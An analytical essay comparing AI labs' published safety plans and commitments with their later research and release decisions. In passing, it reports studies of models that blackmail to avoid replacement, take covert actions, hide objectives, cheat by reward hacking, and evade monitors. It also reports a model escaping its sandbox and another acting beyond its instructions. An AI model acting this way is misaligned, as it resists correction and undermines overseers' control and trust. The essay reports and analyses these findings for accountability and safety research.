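The reconstruction contained nothing that matched the most testable sentence in Anthropic's text. In that sentence, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments in the near future, in a form outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. Six months later it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised several times. An analyst who had given an 80 percent chance that Anthropic would publish such a policy by March 2024 would have scored 0.04. But that forecast would have shown careful reading rather than skill at inference, because Anthropic had already announced the plan.

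Another checkable plan was Anthropic's intention to build model organisms, which are small models trained to have dangerous properties such as deception, so that it could study those properties before they emerged in powerful models. In January 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger reported that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Anthropic had also written that it did not plan to do such research on models capable of serious harm. This is one of the few sentences in the text that rule out an action, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the company counts as "serious harm."

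A forecast of how Anthropic would train its models would have fared worse. Anthropic called process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve of, possibly the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. Outcome-oriented learning instead rewards a model for getting the right result by any route. An analyst could have forecast from Anthropic's statement that it would largely avoid training its products on outcomes. But *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat in coding environments taken from the company's real training, which reward passing the tests. Anthropic broke no commitment, because it had promised only to investigate process-oriented learning and had said it would also study mixtures of the two methods, but outsiders could have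 mistaken its research interest for a plan.

Even with the official text, readers struggled to say what Anthropic would never do. The commenter who wanted a strategy to rule out actions had asked about both Anthropic's intended endpoint and its path there. Another reader of the reconstruction asked what Anthropic would do with AGI if it built it, whether it would help a safety-conscious rival that was closer to AGI, and what evidence would make it give up its experimental approach. Anthropic didn't answer these questions directly in the official text. It wrote that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless" and described its research plans as short-term bets.

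The text did describe how Anthropic would act in three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, a catastrophe is possible but a major research effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and persuade the world not to build very advanced AI. Anthropic said it would act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had enough evidence against it.

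In the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an Anthropic researcher was asked how likely the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios were, and replied that the staff's views averaged out to something close to an even spread. The researcher called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying," but said that more of the company's research was currently aimed at the optimistic end, where progress was easier. A critic answered that such an even spread left Anthropic enough "wiggle room" to justify building larger models whatever anyone argued, because the models would be safe in an optimistic world, needed for research in an intermediate one, and evidence for raising the alarm in a pessimistic one.

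The critic's point is that if Anthropic would build larger models in all three scenarios, an outsider learns nothing from watching it build them about which scenario it thinks it is in. The text would have been much more informative if it had named a test result that would make the company stop building them.

Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the official text, that the text omitted the incentives of founders, funders and employees to accelerate, and how other labs would react to Anthropic. Premise 5 depends on those reactions. One commenter saw a 30 percent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. If so, holding Claude back did less to slow the race than Anthropic had hoped.

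Later statements suggest that the company has become less likely to try to halt AI. In 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* called AI progress "inexorable" and compared it to a bus that people can steer but not stop. Mowshowitz reads the S-1, from the following year, as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 text, which described alerting the world's institutions so that they could act. But Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and it is unclear how much more evidence that alignment is hard the company would need before alerting them.

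### Forecasting research from a company's incentives

Delaney and colleagues instead asked how much each kind of safety research would help AI companies in general with reputation, regulation and the usefulness of their products. They used the answers to make what they called tentative predictions for the next few years.

Model organisms did badly on all three criteria. News that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model might alarm the public, and the results might encourage new regulation. They could also serve as evidence in court that the company knew its products might be unsafe. Because such models tend to be simpler than the best available, studying them teaches a company little about improving its products. Honesty research did much better, since customers will pay for a model that makes fewer false statements.

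The predictions don't seem to have depended much on the paper counts, since the incomplete first version of the study, as Delaney and colleagues summarized it, named the same three approaches as unlikely to become more attractive. The table scores those three approaches and three others that the researchers expected to grow.

| Approach | Main incentives, as seen in 2024 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
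| Model organisms | Bad publicity, legal risk, little use in products | Stays unattractive, though Anthropic may continue | Wrong: OpenAI took it up too |
| Multi-agent safety | Hard to assign blame for failures, but useful as agents spread | More relevant, with some barriers remaining | Unclear: DeepMind active, forecast vague |
| Safety by design | Distant payoff, possibly weaker products | Stays unattractive | Right so far |
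| Honest AI | Trust, and more reliable products | Grows if technical results are promising | Right |
| Power-seeking | Little benefit until models show the behavior | Grows if models show it | Mostly right, on a broad definition |
| Unlearning | Privacy law, safer handling of dangerous knowledge | Grows somewhat | Unclear: labs pursued the aim by other methods |

These scores are based on papers from 2025, and a full count through 2026 could change them. They measure only whether the labs published notable work. The 2024 study found one paper on model organisms in 31 months, so two or three in one year is a clear increase. It found three on honesty, so growth there is harder to establish without repeating the whole search.

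The labs published several prominent papers on honesty in 2025. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models invent answers partly because training and tests reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained a model to add a report on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that the reasoning a model writes down often doesn't mention the hints that influenced its answer. All three papers concern the reliability of products the companies sell, as we would expect if the incentive argument is right.

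Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest in power-seeking once their models began to show it. That seems to be roughly what happened, though it depends on what counts as power-seeking. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where many of them resorted to blackmail in some scenarios to avoid being replaced. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates models for deception, trained models to stop taking covert actions and reported that one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Avoiding replacement and hiding one's actions would both help a system gain power, but neither is the same as accumulating money or influence.

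Unlearning is harder to score. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments that removed information about weapons from a model's training data, so that there was less to unlearn later. Delaney and colleagues had thought this would probably work less well than unlearning, because a model might infer the missing facts and could lose general ability. Anthropic found that it could weaken the model's dangerous knowledge without noticeably harming its other skills. The companies became more interested in limiting models' dangerous knowledge, but an analyst who counted only papers on unlearning might conclude that they had not.

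The forecasters used "safety by design" to mean alternatives to deep learning, such as systems with mathematical proofs of safety. The leading labs still build their models with deep learning. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) comes closest to an exception. It describes small language models trained with most of their connections forced to zero, which made the remaining ones easier to understand. This changes how a model is built for the sake of safety, but it is still deep learning. Such models are also much less efficient to train, which is the kind of obstacle the forecast relied on.

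DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) shows a growing interest in multi-agent safety. It considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of cooperating agents that individually lack it, and proposes governing them through markets with built-in safeguards. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as agents spread but warned that some barriers might remain, a forecast that fits almost any outcome.

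### Why the incentive argument failed on model organisms

The clearest miss was on model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify the goal, and three succeeded. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that, after being trained on bad advice in a narrow area such as health or car repair, behaved badly on unrelated subjects. It traced much of this behavior to patterns inside the model that resembled a toxic character.

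Delaney and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue with it even if incentives generally discouraged it. This exception was sensible, but it made the forecast compatible with Anthropic either stopping or continuing, so only another lab could prove it wrong, as OpenAI did.

The forecast failed partly because the researchers left the companies' values out of the analysis. They explained in a footnote that it was unclear how concern about large-scale risks would affect the choice of research topics, and that companies might become more driven by profit. But Anthropic had already made its choice public. It had officially announced its plan to train dangerous traits into small models 18 months before the forecast, and one of its researchers had said in the discussion that much of its work on dangerous failures used model organisms. An analyst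 who believed Anthropic's statements would have predicted its research better than one who reasoned from incentives.

OpenAI's interest more likely came from the research becoming useful than from the lab's values. By 2025 the labs were training models heavily by rewarding successful results, and the models sometimes learned to cheat. Deliberately flawed models are useful for testing ways to detect and remove such habits, which customers dislike as much as safety researchers do. The forecast was based on the assumption that model organisms would stay simpler than commercial models and have little bearing on them. That assumption no longer held once similar flaws appeared in commercial models.

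The expected effect on reputation may also have been less harmful than the forecasters thought, or even beneficial. Frightening results attract press coverage, but they can also impress the researchers a lab wants to hire. Delaney and colleagues thought impressive interpretability work would appeal to technical talent, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to model organisms.

### How much two cases can show

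Of the six forecasts, three were right, one was wrong and two were too vague to score. Someone flipping a coin would get at least three of the four scorable forecasts right 31 percent of the time. Simply predicting growth in every area would also have scored three out of four, getting model organisms right and safety by design wrong. Safety research as a whole was expanding, so forecasts of growth were easy to get right. A fairer test would measure whether each approach's share of the labs' safety papers rose or fell.

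Distinguishing an analyst who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is guessing would take around 40 independent forecasts by ordinary statistical standards. The two cases can't supply that many, and forecasts about the same three labs in the same years aren't independent. But the cases suggest which inferences are safer. Both attempts predicted the general direction of research well, but neither could predict when a lab would accept a serious loss for safety.

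Other dated reconstructions suggest the same. In 2022, Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours summarizing the plans of more than 20 groups in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They wrote that OpenAI intended to train models on human feedback, use AI to help people judge outputs too complex for them, and eventually automate alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to automate that research, so the description held up well for almost a year. Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, left to continue the work at Anthropic. OpenAI had already described the plan publicly before Thomas and Eli summarized it, so their accuracy mainly shows that OpenAI did pursue its stated strategy for a time.

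They were less sure about Anthropic, and labeled its focus "LLM Outer Alignment (?)". Outer alignment means choosing the right goal to train a model on, while inner alignment means ensuring the trained model pursues that goal. A commenter replied that Anthropic was also working on inner alignment but had not yet published the work. Hubinger's paper on deceptive models appeared less than a year and a half later. Someone who relied on the published record in 2022 would have missed a research program already under way.

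*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critical forum post from 2023, gave a simpler account of the labs' best guess at a plan, which was to use human feedback for current models and then try to extend it to models too capable for people to supervise unaided. Human feedback, including those extensions, turned out to be the largest category in the 80-paper count. The account was right about what the labs published most, but it covered so many methods that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

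*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025) gives a more specific reconstruction. In this account, Anthropic plans to stay at the frontier, reach roughly human-level AI that can help with alignment research, and use weaker models to check powerful ones. It also encourages Western countries to stay ahead of China, and may support a short slowdown once that lead is secure. The writer found no clear plan for what comes next, and marked the sixth step with four question marks. Hubinger's later admission about superintelligence suggests that the writer was right to leave that step open. The S-1's emphasis on using AI to develop better AI also fits the early steps.

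Whether Anthropic will slow down is still unresolved, and the outcome could help distinguish this account from a purely commercial one. The writer thought Anthropic was sincerely preparing people for a pause of perhaps 6 to 12 months, though not ten years. If Mowshowitz is right that the company will slow down only with the rest of the industry, an analyst could now forecast whether Anthropic will, by the end of 2027, endorse a specific, binding proposal for a joint pause. A lab that wants the pause should support a workable proposal even if its own sales would suffer, while a lab that cares mainly about winning would be more likely to find fault with each proposal.

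## What five labs said they would do and what they did

Outsiders can get a lab's strategy wrong because they lack information, but even the lab, which has that information, often departs from its own published plan. How much this should worry a reader depends on the reason. The table gives four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | The lab learned something about a danger or a method | The lab names new evidence that came before the change, and follows it even where this costs money |
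| Changed circumstances | Rivals, funding or laws changed, while the lab's views did not | Outsiders can date the event, and the lab returns to its plan if the event reverses |
| Failed execution | The lab tried to follow the plan and fell short | Late or partial delivery, an admission, a repair |
| Never meant to bind | The lab did not expect to pay for its promise | Exceptions in the original text, no budget, refusals from the start, a change just as the promise becomes expensive |

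A lab can have more than one reason for not doing what it said it would, and it will tend to give the most flattering one. Dates can help check that reason: if a lab drops a promise in June and blames a product that a rival launched in August, the launch can't be the reason. The lab's next step also helps, because a lab that failed at a plan it believes in should try again.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

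OpenAI published an alignment plan in August 2022. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) summarizes it in the same three steps as Thomas and Eli did, ending with AI systems that do alignment research.

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to pursue this last step. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast computing power, and use it to align superintelligence. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, and they aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

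OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years," but gave no schedule, which makes the promise harder to check. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount as of July 2023, while OpenAI's total computing power was growing quickly. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It assumes that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, and that its total use started at 25 units a year and tripled annually.

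| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total use | 25 | 75 | 225 | 675 | 1,000 |
| 20% of the 100 secured units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly at the end | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 20% of everything the company uses | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 | 200 |

In this example, the literal pledge comes to 2 percent of the computing OpenAI would use over the four years. Many people understood it to mean the amount in the last row, which is ten times as much.

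Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody had told the team whether it would get equal amounts of computing each year or most of it in the fourth year. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

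OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 (Goldman, 2024), so the team could not receive the rest of the computing. A share that small in the first year could in theory fit a plan to deliver most of the computing later, but a company with such a plan would have had good reason to tell the team.

According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization instead of keeping them in a separate group. This could have been an improvement if it gave safety researchers more influence over the main models. The original announcement also allowed for the move, since OpenAI had promised the computing to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute.

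That August, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. In 2023 OpenAI had said that the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Altman's wording changed the promise, because the company could now count that existing work toward the 20 percent.

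Public research would not have revealed the problem in time. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the kind of work it had announced. Its members published several more papers in June and July 2024, after the team no longer existed. By the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI's publications on extreme risks also rose sharply in 2024, so an analyst relying on papers would have thought the program was thriving that year. The public learned about the shortage of computing power from Leike's resignation posts and from anonymous sources, more than ten months after the pledge.

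The sources disagree about when the computing shortage began. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman with Sutskever's support and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only leader with enough influence to get it computing power. By their account, the shortage worsened because circumstances changed. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

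The missing schedule supports that last source. If OpenAI had intended to deliver a fifth of the computing it had secured, someone would have had to work out how much that was and when the team would get it. OpenAI's leaders probably meant to support the research but never accepted the number as a limit on their other plans. A change of belief is a weaker explanation, because Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones, only after Leike had resigned.

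Parts of the research plan continued after the team ended. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. It published research on such models, known as model organisms, in 2025. Forecasters who looked only at companies' incentives had not expected this. The announcement was a good guide to what OpenAI would study, but not to how much it would spend.

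### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's later conduct was more cautious than its treatment of the Superalignment team suggests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

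The April 2025 version of that framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as at release. Two weeks after the pause, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as the framework required.

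In this case, OpenAI's practice matched its stated plan, though by then the attack had made the dangers of weak containment very public.

OpenAI's decision about its next model is better evidence. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterward, called the company's general approach trial and error. This time, OpenAI held the model back because of a test, before any customer had used it.

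Outsiders might have predicted from OpenAI's research that it would test GPT-6.1 Astra for covert behavior, but not that it would cancel the release over the results. OpenAI's joint work with Apollo Research showed that OpenAI measured covert behavior and tried to reduce it. That work reported how often models misbehaved, but not how much misbehavior would stop a launch.

OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped Astra 6.1 only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Labs could be shelving other models without anyone outside knowing, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often safety tests prevent a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its restraint but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

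OpenAI's present plan emphasizes containing and checking each model more than the 2023 plan did. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The ideal is a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

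OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. OpenAI aims to contain models in sandboxes during research, to test their alignment and monitor them closely when staff use them, and to protect against misuse and misalignment once customers have access. This plan would have ruled out much of what California alleges about the summer's testing. It is too early to know whether OpenAI follows it.

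It also matters which document a promise is in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, including practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, the critic who debated Anthropic's motives with Dario Amodei, complained that this framework contained no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended the omission as necessary for flexibility. A company that leaves a promise out of the document it writes for regulators probably wants to remain free to change that promise.

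### Anthropic's promise to hold models back

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first such framework from any AI company. The policy set out required sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic said it would pause if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The company later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

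The table shows how the policy changed. The dates come from Anthropic's policy page (2026), and the history of the exception comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider exception, for when a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
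| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause, but new risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports |

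In its first year Anthropic mostly followed the policy, with some lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what the model could do. These were failures of execution, and outsiders would probably not have discovered them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its tests, but it also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, which made the deadline easier to meet.

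Following the policy became more demanding in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. These were meant mainly to make the model harder to steal and to stop people from using it to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied its rule cautiously and activated them.

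In this case public research did show outsiders that Anthropic was building the safeguards it had promised, and gave them a reasonable idea of how much computing those safeguards might need. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of defense: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new ways around the safeguards. Early in 2025 its researchers published a paper on *constitutional classifiers*, filters trained on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The version they tested on ordinary traffic increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 percent.

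Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before having to meet it. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and most of the standard stayed the same. But someone who recorded only that Anthropic had met ASL-3 would have missed that the standard had become easier to meet.

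Anthropic kept another promise in February 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, two weeks before it replaced the policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. The policy had required stronger security against theft by hostile states for more dangerous models, but version 3.0 makes this a recommendation for the industry.

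Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. Anthropic mainly argues that the risk depends on every frontier developer, and that if it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky also stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken, and argued that no one could currently achieve the highest level of security.

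Anthropic also argues that the new policy gives it less reason to play down a model's danger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could force the company to pause or pay for very costly safeguards. Under the new one, it can release a model even after saying that it is dangerous.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The commitment had always had an exception, but many readers took it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Calvin later cited the change as one reason to doubt that the company puts safety first.

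Williams and Freund were initially unhappy with the rewrite but warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could pause as promised, use the promise's exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They had never expected a pause, and they thought using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each release added little to the total risk, so they preferred an open change. They still thought Anthropic could have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and noted that the new reports rely largely on the company's own judgment. The April revision partly addresses that last complaint by letting the trust request outside reviews.

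Changed circumstances explain less of the rewrite than the official account suggests. Anthropic already had less cautious rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen that a pause would help those rivals. By the time of the rewrite, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, so on paper the industry had moved closer to Anthropic's position. Karnofsky did point to one disappointment, that strong enough regulation did not look likely.

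The most obvious change was that keeping the promise would now take more work. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had passed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Passing it would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher, and requires AI to compress two years of progress into one.

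This timing fits a promise that Anthropic made sincerely when it was easy to keep, but would not keep once that became too hard. The original exception was so narrow that it would be unfair to call the promise empty from the start. But the exception added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anyone who compared the two versions had 16 months' warning that the promise depended on other companies, which they could not have learned from any safety paper.

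Other labs had similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could give all three labs a reason to relax their standards, so their frameworks are not independent barriers to a dangerous release.

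### Anthropic's restraint after the rewrite

Within two months of releasing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. An analyst reading version 3.0 would have expected Anthropic to become less willing to hold models back, and could not have inferred this restriction from the text, which no longer referred to cyber operations.

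Anthropic then slowed down, even though the promise that had supposedly required it to do so no longer applied. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies had to make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wrote that the events of the previous few months had convinced him, and gave the sharp acceleration of AI since the summer as one reason.

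Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to an announcement on November 30. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It did not withdraw the models it was already selling.

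A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken Anthropic's share filing to mean that it would not slow down alone. That reading now looks too strong. Still, OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August, so Anthropic was not slowing down alone, and six weeks is much shorter than the pause some critics want. The ChatGPT analysis of the filing had mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect model weights. If this was the same delay, investors could have known about it before they bought the shares.

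*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when trading opened. If investors reward a delay, it is a less costly signal than it appears, though share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning.

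The staff transfers may be more informative. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those 100 are only about 2 percent of its 5,000 to 5,500 employees, but they could have worked on the next model. Outsiders can check some of this later by looking at what those people publish and which teams they join.

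Either a change of mind or outside pressure could explain the delay. Amodei says he changed his mind, and he published his reasons more than two months before announcing the delay. He also said that no security incident had prompted it. But the company was also under growing pressure. Nolan describes a protest by more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. An analyst could separate the two explanations by watching whether Anthropic extends the delay if its safety work falls behind after public attention has moved on.

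Anthropic has kept at least one promise from September, when Amodei's first essay committed it to giving evaluators access like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with them by November.

Anthropic's new promise will be harder to check. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Outsiders can't see when a training run ends or what staff use the model for the next day, but an evaluator inside the company might be able to.

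Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That goes further than the policy, in which the company says only that it is free to pause. But he didn't say what evidence would convince him of this, so an outsider can't tell how close Anthropic is to stopping.

### Google DeepMind's plan and its late reports

Google DeepMind's fullest account of its strategy is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. They divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harm from the way many people and AI systems interact), and focus on the first two.

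To prevent misuse, DeepMind plans to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if so, to restrict access to it and protect its weights. To address misalignment, it will try to train models to pursue the right goals, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. It will also monitor models and limit what they can do, in case the training has failed. The plan assumes that AI will improve without very sudden jumps, which would give researchers a chance to test their defenses on one generation of models before building the next.

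DeepMind has followed this research agenda fairly closely. In May 2025 its researchers published tests of whether a model could evade supervision and whether it understood its own situation well enough to do so. They concluded that models at the time could not do serious harm in this way. A July paper found that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require writing out their reasoning. Both papers support the second line of defense, so someone reading the plan in April could have predicted their subjects.

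DeepMind also provides an unusually clear example of a lab changing its mind. Its interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. In March 2025 the team published evidence that the method did worse than simpler ones at detecting harmful requests, and at the same time announced that it would give the method lower priority. No rival or law had forced the change, and the result made the team's own earlier work look less valuable.

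DeepMind's record on releases is harder to judge, because its plan covers research in much more detail than when it will hold a model back. The lab published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, aiming to put it into practice by early 2025, and revised it in February 2025. That September it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. But much of the framework describes what DeepMind aims to do, and the exception for rivals' conduct makes it difficult to show that the lab has broken it.

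Google did fall short on a related voluntary commitment, made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, to be open about how it assessed the risks of its models. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and a fuller version, with details of the tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 days after the release. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

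Google said it was meeting its commitments and that the first release had been experimental. It planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model, so the risk did not depend on what Google called the release. Google did eventually publish the tests, so the delay looks like a mixture of failed execution and a narrow reading of the promise. Around the launch of Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a separate report on the framework's tests, which suggests it had fixed part of the problem.

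Reading papers would not have revealed this gap either. DeepMind published its plan while the fuller report was still missing, and the plan would have given a reader a favorable impression. Anyone who looked for the report on the day of the release would have seen that it wasn't there.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed the Seoul commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025.

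Meta met the deadline with a week to spare. It said it would stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk, and would not release any that posed a "high" risk, until it had reduced the danger. But a model counts as critical only if it would *uniquely* enable one of the catastrophes Meta describes, such as a large biological attack. If people could already carry out the attack with another tool, Meta could argue that its model didn't qualify, so this strict promise may rarely apply.

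Two months later Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models, so anyone could download and modify them. The model card discussed weapons and cyberattacks too briefly for readers to work out how Meta had applied the new framework or how close the models had come to its thresholds. Meta may have followed its rules carefully, but it published too little for anyone to check.

Meta's wider strategy shifted more openly. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. More capable models are a good reason to reconsider, so Zuckerberg may really have changed his mind. But by then Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with its rivals, which gave it a commercial reason to stop giving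 its best work away. Meta published too little safety research that year to show whether his beliefs had changed.

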